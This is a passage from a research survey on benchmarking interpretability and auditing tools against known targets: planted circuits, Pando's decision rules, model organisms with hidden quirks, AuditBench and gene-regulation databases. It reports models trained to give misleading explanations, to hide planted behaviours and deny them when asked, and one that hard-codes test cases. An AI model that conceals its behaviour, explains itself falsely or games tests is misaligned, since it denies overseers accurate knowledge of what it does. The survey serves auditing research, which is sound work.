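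Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, on IOI and three tasks outside MIB. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. The circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the full model less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. Some disagreement between the two measures is expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a large change can leave a clear one unaltered. But if up to a quarter of pairs are ranked wrongly, small leads on a faithfulness leaderboard shouldn't count for much.

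The variable track has a deeper limit, because Mueller and colleagues wrote the causal models themselves. A high score is strong evidence that the language model has something that works like the variable they had in mind, at least when the featurizer is simple. A low score is ambiguous. On addition in Gemma-2, no method gets above 44 percent at any layer, which could mean that the methods are too weak to find the carry or that Gemma-2 adds in some other way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general procedure. If they are right about Gemma-2, a method that correctly finds no carry still gets a low score.

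## Targets planted in a model on purpose

Planting a mechanism in a model avoids the ambiguity of the low scores on addition in Gemma-2. If a researcher has built a model to carry digits and a method doesn't find the carry mechanism, the method has failed.

A planted mechanism also makes scoring simpler. Suppose a planted circuit has 20 edges and a method returns 25, of which 15 belong to the circuit. The method's precision, the share of the edges it returned that are correct, is 15/25, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of the circuit's edges that it found, is 15/20, or 75 percent. Once researchers agree on which edges are in the circuit, neither number depends on how they patch the rest of the model. The drawback is that the test is less realistic, because the models people want to understand don't have planted mechanisms.

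### Compiled circuits

Tracr is the compiler that produced the tiny model that computes the share of x's in a string. It translates programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). RASP has only operations that a transformer can carry out. Tracr turns operations that change the value at each position separately into MLPs, and operations that average the values at selected positions into attention heads. For example, selecting positions with the values 10 and 20 gives 15.

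Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so a researcher can point to exactly where the model stores it. For example, the model for the share of x's has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current character is an "x", and one holds the running share.

This tidiness also makes compiled models a poor test of discovery methods. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never overlap, whereas ordinary training tends to pack many features into the same dimensions. A method could do well on a compiled model because the model contains little besides the planted mechanism.

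### Training a network to follow a circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the Tracr programs but trained new networks to carry them out. Of the 86 small transformers in their collection, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The training uses interchange interventions, the paired swaps that MIB uses as a test. The researchers assign each part of the program to particular heads or MLPs in the network. They swap a value in the program, make the same swap in the assigned component, and adjust the network's weights so that its output matches the program's.

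This isn't enough to guarantee that the network follows the circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up the outputs of three components, A, B and C, but only A has a role in the program. Training could leave A computing $3x + 2$, B computing $x$ and C computing $-x$. B and C cancel, so the total is always right, and it stays right when A gets its value from another input. But B and C each still affect the output. If $x$ is 1 and B gets the value it would have for $x = 4$, the output rises from 5 to 8.

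Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping an unassigned component. They trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data had the right effect, or no effect where it should have none. The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than those of a compiled one.

They tested five circuit discovery methods on those 16 models. ACDC, which patches edges one by one, clearly beat (p ≈ 0.0004) subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. An earlier comparison had found the two about equal. EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but plain EAP did badly.

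Plain EAP's poor result may be a side effect of the planting. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. Small gradients would make a method less accurate if it multiplies by a single gradient, as plain EAP does. In MIB's ordinary models, plain EAP matched the full model's behaviour nearly as well as the versions with integrated gradients did.

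### The same methods on planted and ordinary circuits

MIB includes one model with a planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on the simplified IOI circuit, in which one part detects the repeated name and later parts raise the logits of all the other names. Since they knew which edges belonged to the circuit, they could score each method's ranking of edges by AUROC. The table compares these scores with the same methods' CMD scores (lower is better) on IOI in GPT-2.

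| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 |
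| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two columns differ considerably. The patching test put EAP with average activations at a disadvantage in GPT-2. On the planted circuit, where the score involves no patching, it does slightly better than the counterfactual version. Information flow routes, which makes no interventions, does as well as EAP-IG-inputs, the method Mueller and colleagues rate best overall.

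Exact patching scores best in GPT-2 but worst on the planted circuit, where its AUROC of 0.28 is so far below chance that reversing its ranking would give 0.72. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to patching one at a time and to the small number of examples they could run, because the method is slow. But too few examples should pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the cause is probably more systematic. The result also comes from a single small model. Even random rankings scored 0.44 on it instead of 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

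Researchers can also use planted circuits to test the faithfulness score itself. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench models, swapped some parts of each planted circuit for others, and compared the altered circuits with the original. When they patched in activations from other prompts, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score in at most 9 percent of comparisons. In those cases, it was worse by less than half a percentage point on average.

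With zeros patched in, this share passed 70 percent in two of the models. In one of those, the higher-scoring circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The training method may explain part of this. Swapping one input for another leaves a constant unchanged, so an unassigned component can still add one to the output. Patching in zeros removes that constant.

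### Planting a rule instead of a circuit

Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of InterpBench because each model performs one small task and has too few features for a dictionary to be useful. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) started instead from Gemma-2-2B, a real language model for which SAEs and transcoders already existed. They planted a decision rule by training the model further, but did not control which components carried it out.

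In one of the three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to buying it. Each car has ten fields. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition each have two values, while year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price are numbers. The rule for answering is a randomly drawn decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 1 might be "yes if the car is used", and a tree of depth 3 tests three fields before every answer. The other scenarios concern choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

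Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, depth and one of three training conditions. They trained each one on 100,000 examples in about a thousand phrasings, and kept only models that followed the rule at least 95 percent of the time. The test used a phrasing that had not appeared in training.

The test of an interpretability tool runs as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model answers for ten randomly chosen cars.
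2. The tool runs on the same ten cars.
3. GPT-5.1 receives the ten cars, the answers and the tool's output, and writes down the rule it thinks the model follows.
4. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share on which it gives the same answer as the fine-tuned model.

GPT-5.1 gets the output of one tool at a time, and nothing else changes between tools. It also does the task with no tool, which gives a black-box baseline. People disagree about whether equal numbers of examples make the comparison fair, but equal numbers do ensure that no tool wins because it came with more examples.

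### Faithful, absent and misleading explanations

If an auditor can learn a model's rule by asking the model, a white-box tool that uncovers the same rule may look impressive but adds nothing. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder and argue that it affects AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, because auditors there can question the models without limit.

Zhong and colleagues controlled what the models learned to say about their decisions. In one condition, the training data contained only yes-or-no answers. In another, each answer came with a faithful reason, such as "no, because condition = New". In the third, the answers were still right, but the reasons came from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. To get an explanation from each model, the researchers started its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let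 it continue for ten tokens.

They also proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten cars and their answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new car and $Y$ the model's answer for it. With $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the listed information and the new car,

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)} .$$

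The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reduces the uncertainty about the new answer for someone who already has everything else. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, no uncertainty is left, so $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can ignore $W$. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between its probability for "yes" and one half. Adding $W$ can therefore raise accuracy by at most the average amount it moves that probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits that amount in terms of the information.

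Suppose that without the tool, "yes" and "no" are equally likely for a new car, and that the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to either 0.7 or 0.3, equally often. Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The mutual information is about 0.082, so the bound on the gain is 0.203, just above the actual gain of 0.2. If the probability instead starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.8 or 1.0, the best guess is "yes" either way, so accuracy stays at 0.9 even though the output is informative and the bound is 0.19.

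### One used BMW

Zhong and colleagues show what several tools produced for a model that had learned to say yes to used cars and no to new ones, without explaining its answers. In their example, the model says yes to a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259. When prompted to continue after "yes, because", it adds nothing.

The simplest gradient tool measures how strongly the margin between "yes" and "no" depends on each input token, then adds up the results for each field's tokens. RelP does the same with modified gradients. For this car, RelP scored the condition at 7.85, the price at 6.82, the year at 4.80 and the colour lowest, at 0.91. The condition is the right field and leads only narrowly, but GPT-5.1 also receives the averages over all ten cars.

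The logit lens converts each layer's activations directly into scores for words, as if that layer were the last. At layer 12, "yes" scored highest. This gives some idea of when the model's answer forms, but doesn't identify any field.

The SAE output was harder to use. Two of the last-layer features with the largest estimated effect on the answer were labeled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and "references to legal or structured standards". Another version of the tool, which kept only features with labels relevant to cars, returned "describing condition" but also features for the BMW brand and for vehicle safety. A BMW feature presumably activates on any BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

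### Which tools improved prediction

The table shows percent accuracy on held-out inputs, averaged over scenarios and depths. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
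| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but with a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When explanations were faithful, no white-box tool did better than asking the model. RelP did find information about the rule, since it beat the ten examples alone by more than six points. When explanations were absent or misleading, the gradient tools gained roughly three to five points over the baseline. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition.

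In the faithful condition, GPT-5.1 received either the explanation or a white-box tool's output, but not both. The result shows that asking for an explanation was as good as using any of the tools. It leaves open whether a tool would help someone who already had the explanation, which is the gain the bound concerns. Explanations alone reached only 81.8 percent, so there was room for a tool to add something.

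The method in the last row uses no language model and nothing from inside the fine-tuned model. A program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It did about as well as the plain gradient in every condition, and with misleading explanations it came within 0.2 points of RelP. Zhong and colleagues include it only for calibration, because it assumes that the rule is a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, its results mean that part of the gradient tools' advantage came from information already in the ten examples, which GPT-5.1 had failed to use.

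Tree depth also matters. Ten example cars are nearly enough to identify a rule with one field, because an irrelevant two-valued field has only about a 1 in 500 chance of matching all ten answers. In the condition without explanations, GPT-5.1 got 94 percent right at depth 1 with no tool. RelP's lead was largest at depths 2 and 3, where it exceeded six points. At depth 4, every tool scored between 56 and 61 percent. With three example cars instead of ten, RelP's lead grew to about ten points in the conditions without a faithful explanation.

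Accuracy somewhat understates how much the gradient tools found, because a rule also needs the right thresholds to predict well. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared the fields named in each recovered rule with those that affected the model's answers. In one model of depth 3, the real fields were colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1, using an improved version of RelP, proposed a rule that gave "yes" for white cars with front-wheel drive and "no" otherwise. The rule missed horsepower but named no wrong fields, so its precision was 1 and its recall 2/3, which gives an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.8. It was right on 75 percent of the other cars.

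Across all models trained without explanations, RelP had an average F1 of 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for the examples alone, 63 percent for SAEs and 60 percent for circuit tracing. RelP's F1 lead of almost 17 points over the examples alone is much larger than its lead of under five points in accuracy.

### What determines a tool's scores

A tool could score a field highly because the field affects the decision, or merely because the tool always scores that field highly. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues took each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields across 80 car models. They calculated what percentage of the total variation in scores depended on which field it was, what further percentage depended on the field's value, and what further percentage depended on whether the field was in the planted rule.

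| Tool | Which field | Value of the field | In the rule or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Plain gradient | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| SAE, favouring rarer features | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| SAE, ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Whether a field is in the rule accounts for about 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, but less than 2.5 percent for the logit lens and the SAE tools. The logit lens scores depend mostly on the field's name. In a separate test of all ten fields, RelP's scores also separated the fields in the rule from the others, with an average AUROC of 0.90. Plain gradients reached 0.85, while the logit lens and the SAE tools were at about 0.50.

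Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradient tools track the decision while the others mostly track the model's representation of the task. For a car, this representation includes the brand and condition, whatever the rule is. This fits the old distinction between information present in a model and information the model uses.

For SAEs, though, the labels may be as much of a problem as the features. The calculation counts a feature towards a field only if its label mentions that field, so it ignores an SAE feature that strongly affects the decision but has a label about artistic expressions. The last row of the table also suggests a labelling problem. That tool ranks features by gradient, and the plain gradient has a clear signal, but almost all of it is lost in the labelled features because the labels of the features the tool selects hardly ever mention cars. Better labels might recover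 some of the signal, but the experiment can't show how much. Circuit tracing was not part of the calculation, so its failure still needs an explanation.

### Objections and replies

The team used SAEs and transcoders trained on the original Gemma-2 and did not retrain them on the fine-tuned models, so they would miss any new features that fine-tuning created. The main reason was cost, but the team also wanted to keep the comparison fair, since training an SAE on car decisions could give it information from extra examples.

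Zhong and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the original features by mixing ordinary text or chat data into the training of some models. RelP kept its lead, and they report no significant gain for the other tools. The logit lens scored 4.4 points above the examples alone when the mixture contained ordinary web text, but on only 60 models. The check did not address the absence of new features, so the objection still partly stands.

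Another objection is that Pando suits gradient tools unusually well. Each field that the planted rule could use appears in the prompt as its own words, so adding up gradients over those words gives that field a score. A real model's decision might depend on something that no particular word expresses, such as whether a customer seems wealthy. Zhong and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest testing rules that depend on hidden or combined features. The positive result for gradients is therefore less likely to carry over to real audits than the finding that a black-box baseline is hard to beat.

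Decision trees are also unlike most of what language models do. Zhong and colleagues chose them because the relevant fields are then known exactly, and they don't claim that models store their policies as trees. They found similar rankings in all three scenarios and with differently formatted prompts. They also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try for about 25 hours to improve the procedure on the car models. It tested 78 variants, including ones with attention weights, probes and SAE features, and its best version still relied on RelP. That version raised accuracy on cars from 80.7 to 82.7 percent, a gain within the margin of error.

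Some scores also vary between runs because GPT-5.1 doesn't always write the same rule. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran RelP five times on one model of depth 3 and got accuracies from 47 to 87 percent. Averaging over hundreds of models removes most of this variation, but a result on a single model is unreliable.

Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. both defend their simple models by arguing that a method that fails in such an easy case is unlikely to succeed in a large model with natural behaviour. This argument holds only if the planted case is easy for the method being tested. InterpBench's tiny gradients probably made plain EAP look worse than it is on ordinary models. In Pando, an SAE trained on general text has to reveal an arbitrary rule about cars that Gemma-2 learned afterwards, which may well be harder than finding a concept that was already in the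 original model.

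## How the way of planting changes the scores

A planted behaviour can also be too easy to find. To give a language model a hidden habit, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of that habit and little else. In ordinary training, a habit would come from a small share of a huge and varied dataset. Minder and colleagues found that the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning often reveals what the fine-tuning was about, even when the model is reading unrelated text. A method that relies on such traces of narrow training could do well on planted models and miss the same habit in a model that picked it up by accident.

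Three projects published in 2026 tested whether the scores change when the same behaviour is planted in different ways. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour.

### One quirk, seven recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. One is a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be set to 450°F. The others are a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

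They used seven training methods. Six start from a finished model:

- **Transcripts:** the model learns to imitate chats that show the quirk.
- **Documents:** the model trains on invented articles, advertisements and résumés that imply the quirk.
- **Preferences:** the model sees pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the one with the quirk. The technique is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

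Each of these comes in two versions, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble ordinary training. OLMo's developers published their training data, so the team could make 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the about 378,000 preference pairs carry the quirk and then repeat the model's original preference stage.

Three quirks, two architectures and seven methods give 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61. The team also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which a clean model of the other architecture learned to imitate the replies of a model with the quirk.

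### Matching the strength of the quirk

A tool will probably find a quirk more easily in a model that shows it more often, however the model was trained. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all model variants with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 test prompts, the integrated OLMo models showed the cake quirk in 31 percent of replies, the Italian quirk in 12 percent and the submarine quirk in 81 percent. The other OLMo variants were within six points of these rates, except for the two cake models trained on documents, which were six to seven points lower.

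Matching variants to within six points is loose when the quirk is rare. The Italian variants of OLMo show their quirk at rates from 9.2 to 14.5 percent, so the strongest shows it about 1.6 times as often as the weakest.

The team also checked that the quirk was hard to spot without tools. A language model read ordinary replies to unrelated prompts and tried to guess what was odd about the model that wrote them. It nearly always failed, but it had some success with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the main results leave out all submarine models trained that way. This is a weak check, since anyone who thought to ask about a war would see submarines in most replies. But the tools also work from prompts on unrelated subjects, so the check shows that they can't succeed just by reading the replies.

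### What the tools found

All four tools in the main comparison work from activation differences: the planted model's activations minus those of the model it was trained from.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated the technique by uncovering secret words that models had been trained to hint at. Here the oracle described the differences. A second language model, which didn't know the quirk, then read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed what had changed.

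Steering adds a scaled-up difference to the planted model's activations while it generates text, which may exaggerate the quirk enough for a reader to notice. The logit lens here scores words from the difference. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how representations change from layer to layer.

Activation oracles gave these average accuracies:

| Models | Correct guesses (percent) |
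|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8 |
| All students | 16.3 |
| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9 |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7 |
| Students of models given DPO after release | 6.0 |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8 |

The oracles did much worse on the models closest to ordinary training. One likely reason is that the integrated models' differences include everything the preference stage taught them, and the quirk is a small part of that. Integrated DPO also scored at or near the bottom on steering for every quirk and both architectures. Students are easier to make than integrated models and were about as hard to interpret when the teacher was trained on preferences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of fine-tuning data leaves a signature in the teacher that the student doesn't inherit.

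The logit lens results show how much scores can differ between the easiest and hardest variants. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the logit lens assigned to words related to the quirk in OLMo, at the best of three layers.

| Training | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 0.07 | 0.88 | 20.8 |
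| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1 | 0.12 | left out |
| Documents, quirk data only | 2.4 | 0.04 | left out |

The easiest submarine variant to detect scores twenty times as high as the hardest, although their quirks are about equally strong. The ranking of the variants also changes with the quirk. Training on transcripts alone made the submarine quirk very easy to find but left almost no trace of the Italian food quirk. Many of the small scores are no higher than noise, which the team estimated by scoring each model for a quirk it didn't have. The 2.4 for integrated DPO on Italian food is probably no higher than noise either, because it comes from layer 7, where no Italian food variant scored above the noise. The Jacobian lens gave broadly similar results, partly because it is identical to the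 logit lens at the last layer.

Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data makes a planted behaviour harder to read. But in eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than the originals, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method was easiest to read. The order of the training data had little effect, but the team tested this only on the cake quirk, which the tools seldom found, so the scores had little room to vary.

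All of these scores depend on having the earlier model to subtract. Without it, the logit lens's best score falls from 68.7 percent to 0.02 percent. Someone auditing a commercial model may well have no suitable earlier version.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are missing from the main results because they gave almost no usable signal. Szablewski and colleagues tried a ready-made dictionary of 16,384 features on 12 of the Gemma models, and counted how many of the features that became more active had labels related to the quirk. On unrelated prompts, only one model scored above the noise, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). On military prompts, all five submarine models scored above it, but an auditor would already have to know to ask about the military. The test covered a single dictionary at one layer of a small model, and the noise estimate came from only seven control scores, so it is weak evidence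 about SAEs in general.

### When planting damages the model

Narrow training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, gives this as a reason to use more natural model organisms. Wang and colleagues, who measured how much RelP's results vary between runs, proposed in the same paper that researchers check a planted model for damage before testing tools on it.

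Their checks compare the model with the planted behaviour to the original on two measures of ability and two of naturalness. The ability measures are general knowledge, tested with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and chat quality, tested with MT-Bench, where a language model grades the replies. For naturalness, one judge tries to distinguish the two models' written reasoning on maths problems, and another counts how many of the words decoded from the activation difference relate to the planted behaviour.

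Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of Pando's car-buying models, all trained to answer without explanations. The models kept 86 percent of the original model's chat quality, and the judge recognised their reasoning 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then planted the same 80 rules again with DPO, using the same number of examples and requiring the same 95 percent accuracy. Chat quality rose to 94 percent of the original model's, and the judge's success rate fell to 55 percent.

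They ran nine tools, including two baselines, on both sets of models, with five runs for each model and tool. They give no average score for each tool before and after retraining, so their results don't show whether the tools' order changed. They do report whether each tool gained more on the models that recovered more, and the logit lens did. Changes in the four checks explained a quarter of the variation in its gains, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link, which depended on individual models, and the other tools showed no link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

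In one model, for example, the rule depended mostly on the car's brand. Before retraining, the logit lens ranked "BMW" 23rd on average for the cars that the model rejected for being BMWs, and GPT-5.1 usually proposed a rule about price alone. After retraining, "BMW" ranked 8th on average, GPT-5.1 usually included the brand, and accuracy rose from 56 to 76 percent. The way the models were trained may partly explain why the logit lens added nothing in Pando's original tests.

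Wang and colleagues also found that the simplicity of the rules confounded their results. Among the original 80 models, the more capable ones had rules that were easier to recover with nearly every tool. But the same was true when GPT-5.1 had only the ten example cars and no tool, and a model's chat ability can't affect that. Some decision trees are simpler than their depth suggests, because both answers to a question lead to the same decision. A single field was enough to reproduce 10 of the 20 rules of depth 2. Simple rules are easier to guess, and planting them does less damage to the model. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for simplicity, the link between capability and recovery disappeared. Simplicity can't explain the logit lens's gains, since each rule was the same before and after retraining.

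The audits were also repeated on 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models. When the logit lens was applied to the planted model alone, with nothing subtracted, it scored higher on more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU). Most of this correlation came from the gap between DPO and the other training methods. For submarines, integrated DPO went from the hardest variant to the easiest. But all of these scores were below 0.1 percent, so the differences would hardly help an auditor.

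For planting, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, no added chat data, and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original. If $W_0$ is the original model and $W_1$ the planted one, the merged model is

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1 .$$

One medical model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients showed this bias as often at $q = 0.8$ as at full strength, but $q = 0.6$ weakened the bias too much.

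More natural models can be easier or harder to audit. Wang and colleagues made 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases. Among the models that prescribed lower doses to Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge. Among the models that over-diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, it revealed less of the bias in those with better chat quality.

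### AuditBench

The Lottery uses tiny models with harmless quirks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B and 14 behaviours that are more worrying, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. It plants each behaviour with either transcripts or documents.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models to imitate replies with the confession edited out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised the original confessions and worked better. The team made 56 models in total, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession.

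The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools didn't use the model's internals. One had the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the first words of its reply. When the agent operated these tools itself, they didn't help (34.5 to 35.0 percent). When a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

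The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents and then SFT, the five tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts and then SFT, and lowered success by almost four points on both kinds of KTO models. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on confessions worked best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 percent because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

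The black-box tools' scores also depended on the training. Raw text completion with a helper reached 87 percent on document models with SFT, which makes sense for models trained to continue documents. On transcript models with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

The agent also has to draw the right conclusion from a useful signal. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The SAE surfaced features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. SAE features helped a lot with a document model that opposed AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with SAE features. It did better still with activation oracles, succeeding in 14 runs, and with two of the black-box tools, succeeding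 in 15 with each.

Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than untrained Llama did but, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, they didn't match the strength of the behaviours across training methods. Document models may therefore be easier to audit partly because they show their behaviours more strongly. Document models also still confess more readily. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, so finding them is little evidence of how well a tool that reads activations works.

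### Reporting the spread

No one has shown that tools that find planted behaviours will also find those that arise in ordinary training. Integrated DPO is the closest test so far, and its results are discouraging, but it changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours acquired earlier to be even harder to detect, but this is untested.

Until someone tests that, researchers comparing tools should plant each behaviour in several ways, including integrated training or distillation from a DPO model. The variants should show the behaviour at similar rates, measured both as a ratio and in percentage points. A white-box tool should get credit only after the same auditor has tried to find the behaviour with ordinary questions and failed.

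The results should then include every variant. The logit lens scored 69 percent on the transcript version of the submarine model and 3 percent on the integrated version, so a team that made only one of them would have reported a very different result from a team that made only the other. Reporting only the average over the five variants, 24 percent, would hide the fact that the score depends mainly on how the model came to have the behaviour, which the tool's user can't choose.

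## Targets from laboratory biology

Biologists knew that GATA1 increases the expression of haemoglobin genes long before anyone trained a transformer on cells. Training a model can't change this fact, and the developers of interpretability methods didn't measure it. Targets from biology therefore avoid the main weakness of planted behaviours, whose scores depend on how someone planted them. However, a low score may reflect a model that never learned the biology rather than a poor method, and the biological record has gaps and errors.

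### What the reference data establish

Comparisons mostly draw on five sources, which record quite different things.

| Source | Meaning of an entry | Evidence of a causal effect? |
|---|---|---|
| TRRUST | Published work reports that a transcription factor regulates a gene | Often, from mixed experiments |
| DoRothEA | One or more kinds of evidence link a transcription factor to a gene | For some entries |
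| STRING | Two proteins bind each other or work together | No |
| UniBind | A transcription factor binds at this place in the DNA | Of binding, but not of regulation |
| Replogle CRISPRi screens | Silencing one gene changes the RNA from another | Yes, direct or indirect |

For TRRUST, a program searched paper abstracts for sentences about regulation, and people then checked those sentences. DoRothEA adds binding data, DNA patterns and co-expression, and grades each pair of regulator and target gene from A to E by the strength of its evidence. Some low-grade pairs rest on a single computational prediction, which may come from co-expression, so a method that detects only co-expression could still score well on them.

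Both databases cover only what people have chosen to study. A missing pair has usually not been tested, but a scoring program counts it as false. Suppose a method proposes 100 pairs and the database contains 10 of them, for a measured precision of 10 percent. If the database contains a random quarter of all true pairs, the real precision is about 40 percent.

STRING's links have no direction and don't show that either protein's gene regulates the other. Co-expression is also part of the evidence for them. Single-cell models learn from co-expression, so STRING isn't fully independent of the models' training data.

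UniBind starts with data from ChIP-seq, an experiment in which biologists pull a transcription factor out of cells together with the DNA attached to it. This narrows the binding site down to a few hundred bases, the letters of DNA. UniBind then uses the factor's preferred DNA pattern, called its motif, to find the exact site. A factor can bind near a gene without changing its expression, so even a perfect map of binding sites would not show which genes the factor regulates.

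The screens are the only source in which every entry comes from an intervention. Replogle and colleagues published the best-known ones in 2022. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) used versions with 2,057 silenced genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and 2,393 in RPE1, a retinal cell line. The median gene has 121 cells in K562 and 72 in RPE1, which is too few to detect weak effects reliably. Tests that treat cells from the same sample as independent also produce too many false positives, because those cells resemble each other. Sometimes the guide molecule fails to silence its intended gene at all.

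### Direct edges and downstream effects

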